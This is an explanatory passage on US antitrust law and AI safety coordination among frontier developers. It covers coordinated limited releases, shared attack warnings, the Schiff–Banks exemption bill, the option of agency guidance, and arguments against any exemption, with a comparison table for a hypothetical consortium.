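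Limited releases are perhaps the best example of why companies might need to coordinate. Suppose two developers have models that are equally good at finding software flaws, and each plans to offer its model only to trusted users for 60 days. If one opens its model to everyone on day 10, a foreign developer can start copying its answers, so the other's restrictions achieve much less over the remaining 50 days. Neither company can prevent this alone, but an agreement to wait could count as an unlawful limit on output.

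Some evidence suggests that antitrust fears already discourage cooperation. Just Security quotes testimony from the director of the Frontier Model Forum that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify this kind of copying, and had not discussed how to counter it. But much of the other evidence comes from companies and their employees, who may find it easier to blame the law than their own reluctance to help competitors. Just Security acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also hinder cooperation.

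The Schiff–Banks bill would leave companies with some legal risk. Because they would have to prove their purpose, a plaintiff with a plausible complaint might still obtain internal documents and force a long case. The exemption would help a company that kept good records more than one that relied on informal calls between researchers.

### The case for guidance

People who prefer guidance to an exemption think existing law already allows legitimate safety cooperation, and companies mainly need to know how the agencies will apply it. The agencies could publish examples, such as a test suite with open admission or a warning system that excludes prices and release dates. They could update those examples as AI changes, without waiting for Congress.

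The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts whether AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate new capabilities need special protection. The most common answer, it reported in November 2026, was to reject a formal exemption but welcome guidance, such as business review letters. One expert worried that Congress would write rules that technology soon made obsolete, or would act for short-term political reasons. Another thought a standards body might be able to address safety concerns under current law.

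At least one expert on the panel would accept either an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, while others saw no need for special treatment. One favoured regulating AI development in advance instead. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel and published selected answers without names or a count, so the survey is better evidence of the range of views than of how common each one is. The survey asked about slowing AI development, but an expert who opposes an exemption for that might still want more protection for a shared safety test.

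The main weakness of guidance is that it governs only the agencies that issue it. The consumers in *Buist* could have sued even if the FTC had approved the companies' plans. The agencies can update guidance easily, but they can also easily withdraw it, as they did in 2024.

### The case against any exemption

On 15 September 2026, Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that request both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Regulations could keep newcomers out, and an exemption would then let the established firms compete less with each other. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

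As with the security audit, the cost of a new regulation would be hardest on a small firm like Wren. If Wren leaves the market and the remaining companies are allowed to agree to release models less often, customers lose both the cheaper competitor and the competition among the others to release new models. This would happen even if the companies' safety concerns were entirely sincere.

Ferguson's argument is strongest against a broad exemption and weaker against one that covers only warnings about attacks, particularly if newcomers can also receive them. His support for new collaboration guidelines is consistent with that argument, because guidelines explain the law without suspending it.

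Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse", but they propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Opponents of an exemption can accept that a slowdown may be necessary. They can ask an elected government to order one instead of letting the largest companies decide when to compete, though Congress may not act in time.

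### What each position means for access rules

The comparison below assumes that the five developers have enough market power to harm competition. The column on guidance also assumes that the agencies issue favourable advice, which they may not do.

| What the consortium does | No new protection | Favourable guidance | The Schiff–Banks bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares warnings about attacks | Probably lawful if it leaves out commercial plans | Less risk of a federal suit | Exempt if security is the exclusive purpose |
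| Denies the warnings to Wren because it has no published safety framework | Rule of reason, moderate risk | Depends on the advice about conditional dealing | Not exempt if the denial is a boycott |
| Agrees on a 30-day delay | Possibly illegal per se | Agencies might agree to use the rule of reason | Exempt if security is the exclusive purpose and the consortium gives notice |
| Cuts off computing power to firms that do not delay | Very high risk | Unlikely to receive approval | Unclear |

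The bill would therefore protect an agreed delay more than an ordinary condition of membership. A consortium that wanted to require a safety framework would still have to justify the requirement, and agency guidance on conditional dealing might help it more than the bill would. If Congress wanted to protect conditions on members' conduct as well, it could require open admission, published criteria and an outside appeal in return for the exemption. The 2004 law on standards bodies already uses similar conditions, though it only reduces damages rather than granting an exemption.

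Opponents of an exemption would keep a consortium under ordinary antitrust law, which already leaves room for milder versions of its test suite, threat database and security audit. The consortium would have to give up refusing to deal with developers that do not pause.
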